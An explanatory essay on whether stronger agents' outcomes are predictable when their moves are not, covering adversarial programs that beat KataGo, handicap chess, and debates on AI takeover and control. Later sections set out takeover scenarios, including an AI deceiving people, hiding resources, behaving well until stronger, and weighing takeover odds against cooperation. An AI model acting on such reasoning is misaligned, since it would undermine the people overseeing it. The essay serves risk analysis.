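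Deep Blue, an IBM chess program, beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict its moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players than Kasparov, so they could not always have predicted its moves. But they knew throughout that it would try to win. The idea of Vingean uncertainty therefore retains Vinge's point that people cannot always predict a smarter agent's actions, but not his conclusion that they can foresee nothing.

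Even people who closely study programs that play the board game Go cannot predict their moves. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, spends more than ten hours a day with these programs, according to Yangcheng Evening News's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026) ("The Third Human–Machine Go Match Begins"). His moves match the programs' suggestions 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. If he guessed that a program would play whatever he would, and each guess had a 37.5% chance of being right, he would get ten in a row about once in 18,000 attempts.

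In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares extend the idea to AI systems that act in the world. They argue that the smarter such a system is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict its success. As with Kasparov, predicting success is useful only to someone who knows the system's goal.

### The same guesses, but a different result

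Suppose that before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator writes down a probability for every legal move. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks each move at random according to these probabilities. At every turn, the spectator assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but would bet on Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose.

A simplified game shows how this is possible. At each of ten turns, the machine has two plausible moves, one that keeps the game winnable and one that loses it. Deep Blue always finds the good move. The spectator cannot tell which move is good and gives each 50%, so RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin. Its chance of still having a winnable game after ten turns is (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

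Deep Blue's moves are correlated with which move is good, which the spectator doesn't know. The probability that the machine plays A is 1/2 for both Deep Blue and RandomBlue, but the probability that A is good and the machine plays it is 1/2 for Deep Blue and only 1/4 for RandomBlue.

The rules of chess already determine which move is good, so a logically omniscient spectator could not hold this combination of beliefs. Such a spectator would obey the chain rule of probability,

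P(m₁, m₂, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁),

where m₁ to mₙ are all the moves of a game. If two machines have the same probabilities at every turn and face the same opponent, every complete game is equally likely with either of them. The rules fix who wins each game, so adding up the probabilities of all the winning games gives both machines the same chance. In the simplified game, a logically omniscient spectator would know the good move and give it 100%, and RandomBlue would then play exactly like Deep Blue. A real spectator cannot add up all possible games of chess, so their beliefs about the moves don't contain everything they believe about the result.

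A spectator should also interpret a surprising move differently depending on which machine plays it. Suppose the spectator thinks that an obvious move would give the machine a 60% chance of winning, assuming good play afterwards, and that a strange move would give it 20%. If RandomBlue plays the strange move, someone who has bet on RandomBlue should be disappointed, because a random choice is no evidence that the move is better than it looked. But Deep Blue chose the strange move over the obvious one. Unless the obvious move is worse than it looked, the strange one must give Deep Blue at least a 60% chance of winning, and perhaps much more. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a surprising move from a stronger player as information about consequences of the rules that the spectator had not worked out.

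This inference requires other evidence that the player is strong and still playing well. In 2016 the Go champion Lee Sedol played a move in his fourth game against Google DeepMind's AlphaGo that the program had not anticipated. AlphaGo answered with a series of elementary mistakes and eventually resigned. A spectator who mistook those strange replies for a deep plan would have grown more confident in AlphaGo while it was losing. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out more generally that a program can be unpredictable because it searches options people rarely consider, and still be less competent than they are.

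### What a rating predicts

Chess ratings use past results to make forecasts of this kind. In the Elo system, a player whose rating is D points above the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. D is negative for the weaker player. With a gap of 800 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01.

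A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of only 0.64 per game, so the result of a single game is quite uncertain. But if we ignore draws and assume the games are independent, the stronger player has about a 99.8% chance of winning most of 101 games.

The formula contains nothing about openings, tactics or any particular move. It can forecast a game between players who have never met because it assumes the odds of winning multiply. Suppose Ann beats Ben ten times for each loss, and Ben does the same against Carol. Ann is then rated 400 points above Ben and 800 above Carol, and should beat Carol a hundred times for each loss. This assumption fails if Carol has a way of playing that works only against Ann. Ratings also cannot describe three players who each reliably beat the next in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors.

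### Averaging and correction

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that nothing about his puzzle requires intelligence. A fair coin has no goal and nobody can predict a single toss, but in 10,000 tosses the share of heads has about a 95% chance of falling between 49% and 51%.

The objection is right that an unpredictable route to a predictable outcome doesn't prove intelligence, as the melting ice cube also shows. But the coin's result is predictable for a different reason than the chess player's win. A random-number generator with the same probabilities as the coin would produce an equally predictable share of heads, whereas RandomBlue, which replaces a chess player in the same way, loses.

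The two processes also respond differently to interference. The number of heads is predictable because many independent flips average out. If someone turns the first 100 of the 10,000 coins to tails, the other 9,900 are unaffected, and the expected number of heads falls from 5,000 to 4,950. The arrival of Yudkowsky's friend, however, is predictable because the friend corrects mistakes on the way to a goal. If roadworks send the friend the wrong way, the friend chooses another road and still reaches the airport.

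Correction doesn't require much intelligence either. Another reader gave the example of a thermostat set to 20 °C. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room, but the room will stay close to 20 °C. An intelligent agent can correct for many more kinds of disturbance. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat can do nothing, but a person can call an engineer or light a fire.

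Someone who relies on averaging needs evidence that the events are independent and that their probabilities are stable. If 10,000 coins are stuck to one board, for example, they will all land the same way. Relying on an agent to correct for disturbances requires evidence that it has overcome ones like those ahead. A friend's thousand easy drives to the airport are little evidence of what the friend would do if the only bridge closed.

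The forecast for the 101-game match relies on both correction and averaging. Within each game, the stronger player corrects mistakes and answers threats, which gives an expected score of 0.64. Averaging over the games turns this into a 99.8% chance of winning the match, but only if the games are independent. They may not be, because an opponent who finds a trick that works in one game may be able to repeat it in the rest.

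### When the result is predictable

A forecast like the one about Kasparov requires knowing the player's goal, since Kasparov might deliberately lose to encourage a child. The player must also have shown an advantage at that particular task, which is hardly possible in a game like tic-tac-toe that leaves little room for skill.

The player also needs room to correct mistakes. A driver with two hours to spare can recover from a wrong turn that would probably make a driver with three minutes to spare late. Finally, any handicap must be too small to outweigh the player's advantage.

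In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, in a match that tested the last two conditions. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines, and try to surround more territory than the other. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Shin started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns.

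KataGo won the first game. Its third move surprised Shin so much that he thought of asking for a restart, and KataGo took control after he made a small mistake on move 90. Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) ("Korean Player Shin Jin-seo Defeats KataGo") describes how he changed his approach in the second game, choosing an opening with a long, well-studied sequence of moves that quickly filled much of the board. This left KataGo less space to catch up, and Shin won by 4.5 points. He won the third game by 11.5 points, and the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun credits his strategy of avoiding fights and securing territory.

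Most people in the Go world had expected Shin to lose the match, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, and thought that even one win would be a success. KataGo had previously won overwhelmingly against professionals who received the same two-stone handicap. Guancha also reports that Shin started the third game with a 99% chance of winning. That is presumably a Go program's estimate, which would assume equally strong play by both sides. It therefore reflected only the handicap, whereas people expected Shin to lose mainly because of the difference in skill.

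Three games are weak evidence of which side was the favourite. If Shin had a 30% chance in each game, he would win at least two of three about 22% of the time. If he had only a 10% chance, he would do so about 3% of the time, so the match is reasonable evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. It also suggests that a weaker player can do better by limiting a stronger player's chances to make corrections than by trying to predict its moves.

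### How a weak program beat KataGo

A few years earlier, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, had trained a much weaker program that beat KataGo without any handicap in 97.3% of 1,000 games. By the conditions above, KataGo should have beaten almost any challenger, because its goal was known, it was far stronger than the best professionals, and a game of Go lasts long enough to recover from many mistakes.

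Go programs usually train by playing against themselves. The new program, which Wang and colleagues call an adversary, instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Most Go programs choose a move by simulating possible replies, and assume that the opponent would reply as they would. The adversary instead ran KataGo's neural network on each simulated position and used the output as the reply. It could run the network on any position but could not inspect the numbers inside. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

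The adversary first won by making KataGo pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary arranged the stones so that it was ahead at that moment under the rules KataGo had trained on. This worked in 99.9% of games when KataGo chose its moves without searching ahead, and training the adversary took only 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked this strategy by preventing KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result.

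They trained a second adversary against this version, using about 14% as much compute as KataGo's training took. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. Searching further ahead helps, but KataGo still loses most games. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than any human, but it lost 97.3% of games against the adversary. With ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

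The adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Its score of 97.3% against KataGo would put its rating about 620 points above KataGo's, but KataGo ranks above professionals, who rank above the amateurs who beat the adversary. No set of ratings can fit all of these results.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone advantage. A human professional with that advantage would almost certainly beat any opponent.

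The general forecast that KataGo would win remained good for ordinary opponents. Suppose one opponent in 1,000 uses the ring trick and KataGo beats everyone else. Someone who always gives KataGo a 99.9% chance of winning will be well calibrated over many games. But if they learn that the next opponent has practised against a copy of KataGo, the right forecast may be closer to 3%. KataGo's record against professionals was strong evidence of how it would do against opponents who tried to play well, but weak evidence of how it would do against one trained only to find its mistakes.

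Wang and colleagues knew in advance that KataGo must have weaknesses, because nobody can calculate perfect play in Go. The surprise was how large the weaknesses were and how easily a program could find them. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to study, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

### Attempts to fix it

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small share of its practice games started from positions in which the trick was already under way. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original adversary. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different version of the trick to win 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 visits.

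*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) retested this defence after KataGo had trained for longer, and tested two others. In one, KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the weakness came from the kind KataGo uses.

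| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo after practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped, since an attacker now usually needs more computation to win and wins less often when KataGo searches deeply. One new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, each of the three defences failed against at least one new adversary. Most of these adversaries used a version of the ring that people can barely tell from the original and can defend against just as easily. One used a new attack that gets KataGo to give away two stones as if it could then capture one back. The recapture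 is forbidden by a rule against repeating an earlier position, which was in force during KataGo's training.

Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, explained that the ring is so hard to eliminate because rings can differ in size and in many other ways, which gives a vast number of combinations. An adversary has little reason to look for another ring once it has found one that works, so training against that one leaves most of the others untested. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so a faster way of finding attacks would help the defence.

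Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against itself rarely meets positions it would never create, and if one does arise, both sides misjudge it in the same way. The team suggests training against a varied population of opponents instead. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of such methods in another two-player game. The methods made the trained players harder to exploit, but a new opponent that practised against any one of these fixed players eventually won more than half their games. That is a much weaker result than 97%, and any fixed strategy short of perfect play can lose this way to an opponent with enough practice.

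Go programs have not clearly overcome the problem since. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still describes KataGo as one of the best open-source programs and cites the adversaries as evidence that such programs need to be checked against exact solutions. Shin's wins in 2026 are not evidence either way, because he seems to have won by protecting his lead rather than by setting this kind of trap.

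Unlike most opponents in real life, the adversaries could practice without limit against a copy of the program that never learned from its defeats. A program that kept learning might stop losing to a trick after a few games. Keeping the program secret would give only limited protection, because a trick found in one program can work in another. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Human players have since used the ring to beat FineArt, whose code is not public.

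## Whether a system that is not omniscient could still take control from people

A strong Go program will usually beat a weaker player, although nobody can predict its moves and a trick sometimes works against it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect a superintelligence to kill everyone, but they do not claim to know how.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls a prediction an "easy call" if almost every path leads to the same ending, and a "hard call" if small changes in circumstances could alter the answer. Adler points out in his review that the book makes no claim about when or how someone will build a superintelligence, or what steps it would take to win, because these are hard calls. Quirk collected the book's easy calls. One is that your next lottery ticket will not win, and another, which someone could have made in 1975, is that future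 chess programs will not throw away their queens.

The argument has four steps:

1. Some endings are easy calls, even when the paths to them are hard calls.
2. A superintelligence would steer the world towards its own goals.
3. Those goals would conflict with human survival.
4. People would therefore lose, by a route that nobody can name in advance.

Chess is good evidence that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it, and some evidence that a system can steer towards a goal without being nearly omniscient. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* argues that Stockfish wins even though it does not understand every position better than people do.

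But chess is no evidence that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human survival, because programmers gave Stockfish the goal of winning and the rules make its win the opponent's loss. In Adler's summary, Yudkowsky and Soares instead argue that training shapes an AI's goals only loosely, much as evolution gave people a taste for nutritious food but nothing in that process clearly predicted they would like ice cream. Removing people might then serve a system's unintended goals, because people use resources it needs or because they could build a rival.

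The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the superintelligence would steer events well enough to overcome everything people could use against it. This is easier to accept under the book's definition, which requires a superintelligence to be smarter than humanity collectively. A system that exceeds the best individual at nearly all tasks might not meet that standard. According to a review on the legal and security site Lawfare, it is an open question whether a hostile AI would succeed, how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one.

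### A known ending and an unknown path

An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares contradict themselves when they say that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do but predict that it will kill everyone.

They reply that predicting how something ends is different from predicting how it gets there, as it was with Kasparov's games. You can be almost certain that your lottery ticket won't win without knowing which numbers will come up.

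The reply works only if there is an independent reason to think almost all paths lead to the predicted ending. That reason is the number of possible tickets for the lottery, physics for a melting ice cube, and thousands of past games for Stockfish. There is no such count, law or record for superintelligence, so confidence in the ending can be no greater than confidence in the premises. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance that its goals would conflict with human survival, and a 70% chance that it would win if they did, should put the chance of both at 49%.

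Quirk similarly complains that the comparison with ice suggests a confidence close to that of a natural law. The book itself mentions that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović survived when her plane broke up in 1972, though her death would have seemed an easy call. Adler isn't certain of the argument either, but he thinks even a 1–2% chance of everyone dying would be an outlandish risk to accept. If he is right, caution is justified even if the outcome isn't an easy call.

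Readers can also reasonably ask for examples, because if many routes lead to a takeover, people should be able to sketch a few, even if the real one would be different. The book includes such a story, and Quirk worries that readers who find it implausible will think they have refuted the whole argument. One implausible story is only weak evidence against the argument. But if every story failed for the same reason, such as needing factories that only people can run, we would have good reason to doubt the conclusion.

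### What the real world adds to chess

A more serious objection is that chess has a known goal, equal forces and fixed rules, and the real world has none of these.

Without the fixed rules of chess, an AI would have options that the chess engine Stockfish lacks. Commenters on *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a 2023 post by titotal, discussed some of them. An AI that was clever but short of resources could make allies, deceive people, hide, and gather resources in secret. It also would not have to wait its turn, so a fast system might make a thousand moves for each human one.

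A plan that exploits a rule can also fail if the people who made the rule notice in time and replace it. One commenter thought that human institutions would be easy to topple, and gave the example of Operation Bernhard, a Nazi plan to flood Britain with forged banknotes. Another replied that the government could have used tax and bank records to restore people's balances, then issued notes that were harder to forge.

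People would start with far more resources than an AI. They run the power stations, chip factories and armies, and the AI would have whatever its developers had given it. Whether people could keep control depends partly on how large a lead in resources makes up for a lack of skill, and chess players have long measured this in their game.

### Handicap chess

A much stronger chess player can give a weaker one odds by starting without some pieces. titotal, whose chess rating is about 1100, played Stockfish 14, rated about 3549, this way. By the Elo formula, titotal would have about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning an ordinary game.

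When Stockfish played without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. He won about half when it played without both bishops. With only a rook missing, he needed about 50 games to get one win, and with only a knight missing, he won none.

titotal won by trading pieces. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points and a knight or bishop three, titotal started with 39 points against 30, which is 30% more. After both sides had lost their knights and bishops, it was 27 against 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left with which to set traps. A rook helps less because it starts in a corner and usually comes into play late, so Stockfish could fight the opening on nearly equal terms.

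titotal concluded that there is always some lead in resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome, so a victory of "brain over brawn" is not obvious. If people discovered a hostile AI early, while it still needed them for electricity, their lead might be large enough.

Many readers objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves as if the other side will reply perfectly, and a perfect player with an extra queen would never lose. This method therefore gives little preference to confusing positions over simple ones, whereas a human master would set traps.

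In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) used the chess engine Leela to measure how much an engine's assumption about its opponent's play matters. As Leela's usual search examines more positions, it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so the modeled opponent plays closer to perfectly. Joshi changed the search to stop revising the opponent's likely replies after examining them a set number of times. The engine then searches its own moves more deeply while still assuming that the opponent will make mistakes. He tested both versions against the same opponent, with each version playing without its queen.

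| Positions examined per move | Wins when expecting ever better replies | Wins when expecting mistakes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

The ordinary version eventually got worse with more thinking, because it was reasoning about an opponent who did not exist, while the other version kept improving.

Volunteers have built versions of the chess engine Leela for handicap games, and they trained one of them on games against an engine that imitates strong human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that this version started each game a knight down against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 of 18 games, losing two. The best earlier result at that handicap and speed was by the engine Komodo, which scored 7 points out of 21 against grandmasters.

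The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these bots on his home computers. His *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* describes matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast players. Nakamura drew a very fast match in which Leela started without its queen, but lost when Leela started without a rook or a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports slower games against players with an average rating of 2166, and the project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which the bot gave up its queen in return for a knight.

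| Leela's handicap | Opponent | Starting time per player | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes | 15–3 |
| Knight | Nakamura | a few minutes | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | mostly 3 minutes | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | Strong players in Jerusalem | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| Queen for knight | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

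Xiong was the only player to win the prize for beating the queen-for-knight bot, although several other grandmasters tried. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, as measured by the chess site Lichess, and some players lost despite scoring above 90%.

### What the handicap results imply

titotal's general point still holds, because a large enough handicap does beat these bots. In March 2025, Kaufman estimated that a typical international master, rated about 2400, would win a fast match if Leela gave a queen, while a typical player rated 2300 would lose one. But against Stockfish, a queen had been enough for someone rated 1100. Part of this gap is due to time, as titotal's games were apparently untimed. At rook odds, Leela performed about 600 rating points better in three-minute games than in 90-minute ones. Still, anyone who used the Stockfish games to judge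 how safe an extra queen makes a player would have been badly wrong, because they had tested an opponent that did not exploit mistakes.

Resources also help more when their owners can use them well. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimate that an extra knight in chess is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master, about 600 to a player rated 1800 and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway. Similarly, humanity's factories and armies would be a smaller advantage if governments could not agree on whether there was a threat or who should respond.

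Practice also made a difference. Xiong had a losing record on his first day against the bot, and he said earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped him. People might not get such practice against a superintelligence. Adler stresses what Yudkowsky and Soares call the gap between before and after. People can test and correct their methods while the AI is too weak to kill everyone, but once it is strong enough, the methods have to work the first time.

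But the AI would also lack practice. Leela's bots had played more than a million handicap games by December 2025, and Stockfish, which nobody had prepared for such games, played them poorly. A superintelligence could not rehearse defeating real governments. It could practice on simulations or smaller targets, but these might differ from real governments in important ways.

One critic of titotal's post wrote that the experiment gives "essentially zero information about any question of importance", since nobody knows what would count as a queen in a conflict with an AI. titotal largely accepts this. Another difficulty is that a chess player has to start with the agreed handicap, whereas an AI could behave well until its position had improved. Developers might retrain the AI or build a rival while it waited, but its handicap by the time it acted could be much smaller than today.

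### Long plans and failed steps

A system that cannot foresee everything will sometimes fail at a step of its plan. If a plan has 100 steps and each works 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan works with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

Now let the system try each step a second time if the first attempt fails. A step then fails only if both attempts do, which happens once in 10,000 times, and the plan works with probability

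(1 − 0.01²)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

The system has only noticed its failures and tried again, without getting any better at predicting outcomes. This is why closed-loop plans can succeed where open-loop plans do not.

This calculation assumes that a failure has no other consequences. In a conflict, a failed attempt to break into a computer or bribe an official may alert people. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 first attempts will fail, so a system that needed to remain unnoticed throughout would again have a 37% chance of success.

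People's response to a failure may also make later steps harder without stopping the plan. If every attempt after the first failure works 90% of the time instead of 99%, still with one retry per step, the plan succeeds about 70% of the time. If those attempts work only 50% of the time, the figure is about 37% again, because the system hardly ever finishes once a step has failed. The value of retrying therefore depends on how quickly people notice a failure and how much they can do about it.

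Retrying also helps less if the attempts fail for the same reason. For example, a system that has misjudged an official's loyalty will probably misjudge it again an hour later.

A good planner would try to avoid plans that need 100 steps. A plan with ten steps, each 99% likely to work, succeeds about 90% of the time without retries. In a discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay, one commenter argued that a capable system would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things. This is a good reply to stories in which an AI wins through a long chain of precisely calculated effects, since chaos does rule out such chains. But the argument doesn't show that a short, robust plan exists for every goal.

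Quirk notes that the book describes many separate routes to victory, only one of which has to work. If a system can try ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. But if people would shut it down after the first failure, its chance is only 10%.

These odds may also affect whether an AI tries at all. According to *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, classic arguments about AI risk assume that an AI could take over very easily and in many ways. Without that assumption, the AI faces a more complicated choice. If it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and continued cooperation at 50, it should try when its chance of success is 70% but not when it is 37%. An effective alarm could therefore deter it without guaranteeing its defeat. An AI that expected to gain nothing from cooperation would not have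 this reason to hold back.

### Does skill matter less over long horizons?

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, argue that AI would have a smaller advantage over people in long-term planning than in short-term work. The further ahead one looks, the more chaos and other people's choices make events unpredictable, until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. They therefore expect AI to be far better than people at short-term work that someone can check when it is finished, such as engineering, but to have a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country.

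Barak and Edelman also think that most accounts describe the wrong contest, because people facing an AI that plans for the long term would have help from AI tools with only short-term goals. They imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They do not expect the all-AI firm to have an insurmountable advantage.

Their evidence includes cognitive test scores from Swedish army entrance exams. Doctors average 7.4 and economists 7.0, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees average 6.7 and mayors 6.2. If processing information were the key to leadership, they argue, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. AI Impacts replies that the same pattern would appear if leaders also needed something else, such as charisma. Scores also rise with company size, from 5.8 for chief executives with 10 to 24 employees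 to 6.7 for those with at least 250, which suggests that intelligence matters when more people are involved. Differences among Swedish men are, however, a poor guide to what a far more intelligent system could do.

AI Impacts accepts that chaos reduces the benefit of extra intelligence, but concludes that Barak and Edelman have shown only that the gap in skill is smaller than one might expect, not close to zero. Their comparison of firms has another weakness. The firm may be slower than its rival if its human chief executive checks every recommendation, but if the executive approves whatever the AI advisers suggest, AI is in effect setting the strategy.

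A takeover might not require long-term planning either. Barak and Edelman expect AI to excel at hacking and technological research, which are short-term tasks that could give a system money, computers and weapons. But they argue that people could use the same abilities to build provably secure software. Whether defence keeps up then depends on who has more of these tools and uses them sooner, rather than on who can predict further ahead.

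They also doubt that such a system could manipulate people, and point out that it is hard to talk a dog out of a bone. That is true, but most owners can get the bone by offering the dog meat.

### Numbers, speed and power

The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that Heninger and Johnson's essay combines two separate questions. He agrees that a superintelligence would not be omniscient, but thinks it could still be far more capable than people. He imagines, for example, an AI that does whatever 10 trillion unusually clever and conscientious people would do if they worked together at 100 times human speed and controlled trillions of robots.

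Such a system would do as much thinking in a day as the world's eight billion people do in about 340 years. It might not forecast next month's weather any better than a good meteorologist, but it could develop technology, look for weaknesses and respond to events far faster than any government. Byrnes therefore shows that a system could have a large enough advantage to prevail without being nearly omniscient. His example doesn't show how a system would gain that advantage starting from one data centre. The robots are already an enormous resource, and someone would have to build them and the computers.

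A comment on the newsletter Understanding AI uses fusion reactors as a real example of the value of speed. The hot plasma is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but control systems that are very fast and not very clever hold it in place. These systems also need powerful magnets, which speed cannot replace.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the right thing to measure is power, not intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". Technology has made people much more powerful without much change in their brains. A very intelligent system that could not move money, run machines or give orders would have little power, however good its plans were.

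In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project responds to their claim that intelligence is hard to define and doesn't fit on a single scale. It argues that size doesn't either, since a long, thin snake may be larger or smaller than a person depending on what you measure, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than both. The project accepts that there is a limit to forecasting and persuasion but sees no reason for it to be at the human level. Someone writing in 1980 might have put the limit on forecasting at the level of professional pundits, but superforecasters later did better.

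These replies are convincing about intelligence, but they don't show that it leads to power. The AI Futures Project addresses that question more directly when it compares a hostile superintelligence to Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. A good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but not from an agency determined to get them. But the comparison partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since Mossad is dangerous largely because a state gives it money, agents and legal protection.

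A better argument is that people may hand over power without resisting. The AI Futures Project expects AI developers, governments and armed forces to be the most important users of advanced AI. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, and $800 million in contracts that the US Defense Department had signed with four AI companies by mid-2025. Officials can still ignore an AI's advice, but if they and military officers come to depend on it, the system could have great influence without directly controlling any machine.

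### Which disagreements are about prediction

Better forecasting could settle only some of these disputes. Barak and Edelman would be wrong about long horizons if strategies set by AI systems succeeded over many years much more often than strategies set by people with AI advisers. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about a human ceiling is also largely about prediction.

Their claim about power, on the other hand, could be true even if AI forecast far better than any person. titotal writes that it is hard to outthink a missile heading for your server farm at 800 kilometres an hour, and knowing when it will arrive doesn't stop it. Byrnes's argument could hold even if AI never forecast better than the best human teams, because trillions of fast copies would still have an enormous advantage in the work they could do.

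Joshi's results on handicap chess suggest that knowing what mistakes an opponent will make can partly make up for having fewer pieces. But a system can use this knowledge only if it is able to act, and how large its handicap is depends on the computers, money and machines people let it control.

The premise that a superintelligence's goals would conflict with human survival is separate from claims about how well it could predict events or what resources it would control. A system could foresee a great deal and control every factory on Earth without harming anyone if its goals gave it no reason to.

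## What people need to know about an AI system to keep control of it

A superintelligence that could take control from people would still need a reason to try, so keeping control depends largely on what its goals are and whether people can find them out. People may also be able to keep control by knowing other things, such as whether each of the system's results is correct.

People control an AI system when they can set its goals, notice when it departs from them, and stop it. Taxi passengers have this kind of control. They can name a destination, check on a map that the car is heading there, and get out if it isn't, without needing to predict when the driver will change lanes.

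Yampolskiy (2020) sets a higher standard. *On Controllability of AI* combines dozens of definitions of the control problem into one question, how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and argues that partial safety doesn't exist when everyone's survival is at stake. He is right that one failure could be fatal, but people who would notice 99 out of 100 departures in time are still much safer than people who would notice 50.

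Each part of control requires different knowledge. To set a goal, people have to know how their training and instructions affect what the system pursues. To notice when the system departs from that goal, they have to observe something that differs when it does. Stopping a system may require the least knowledge, since cutting the power to a chess computer ends the game no matter what move it was about to play. But people have to stop the system in time, and one with a reason to keep running might act before they do.

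### Predicting every action

The most demanding thing people could know about a system is exactly what it will do. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* holds that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, people cannot know this about a system smarter than they are. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, could not always have predicted its moves.

A reader correctly objected that someone could work through Deep Blue's program on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so reproducing three minutes of its search at one position a second would take about 1,100 years. The principle therefore applies to people who have to predict in a reasonable time without a machine's help. Running a copy of the program is much faster. This works well for a chess position, but a copy of a system that acts in the world would also need every input the original is about to receive.

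Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the idea into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

At most, the proof shows that people can't predict every decision a superintelligence makes. They might still predict most of them, including its answer when asked to add two and two. The proof also assumes that anyone who can match a system's decisions is as intelligent as the system, which is false of someone who matches them by running a copy of it.

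More importantly, people can often predict a property of all of a system's actions without predicting any of them. Let a(s) be the action a system takes in situation s, and let S be the set of acceptable actions. Predicting the system completely means knowing a(s) for every s. Keeping control may only require knowing that

a(s) ∈ S for every s.

People can predict that Stockfish's moves will be legal, even though nobody can predict all of the moves. If a system has 1,024 equally likely actions, it takes ten bits of information to identify the one it will choose. It takes at most one bit to say whether that action is acceptable, and none if the design rules out every unacceptable action.

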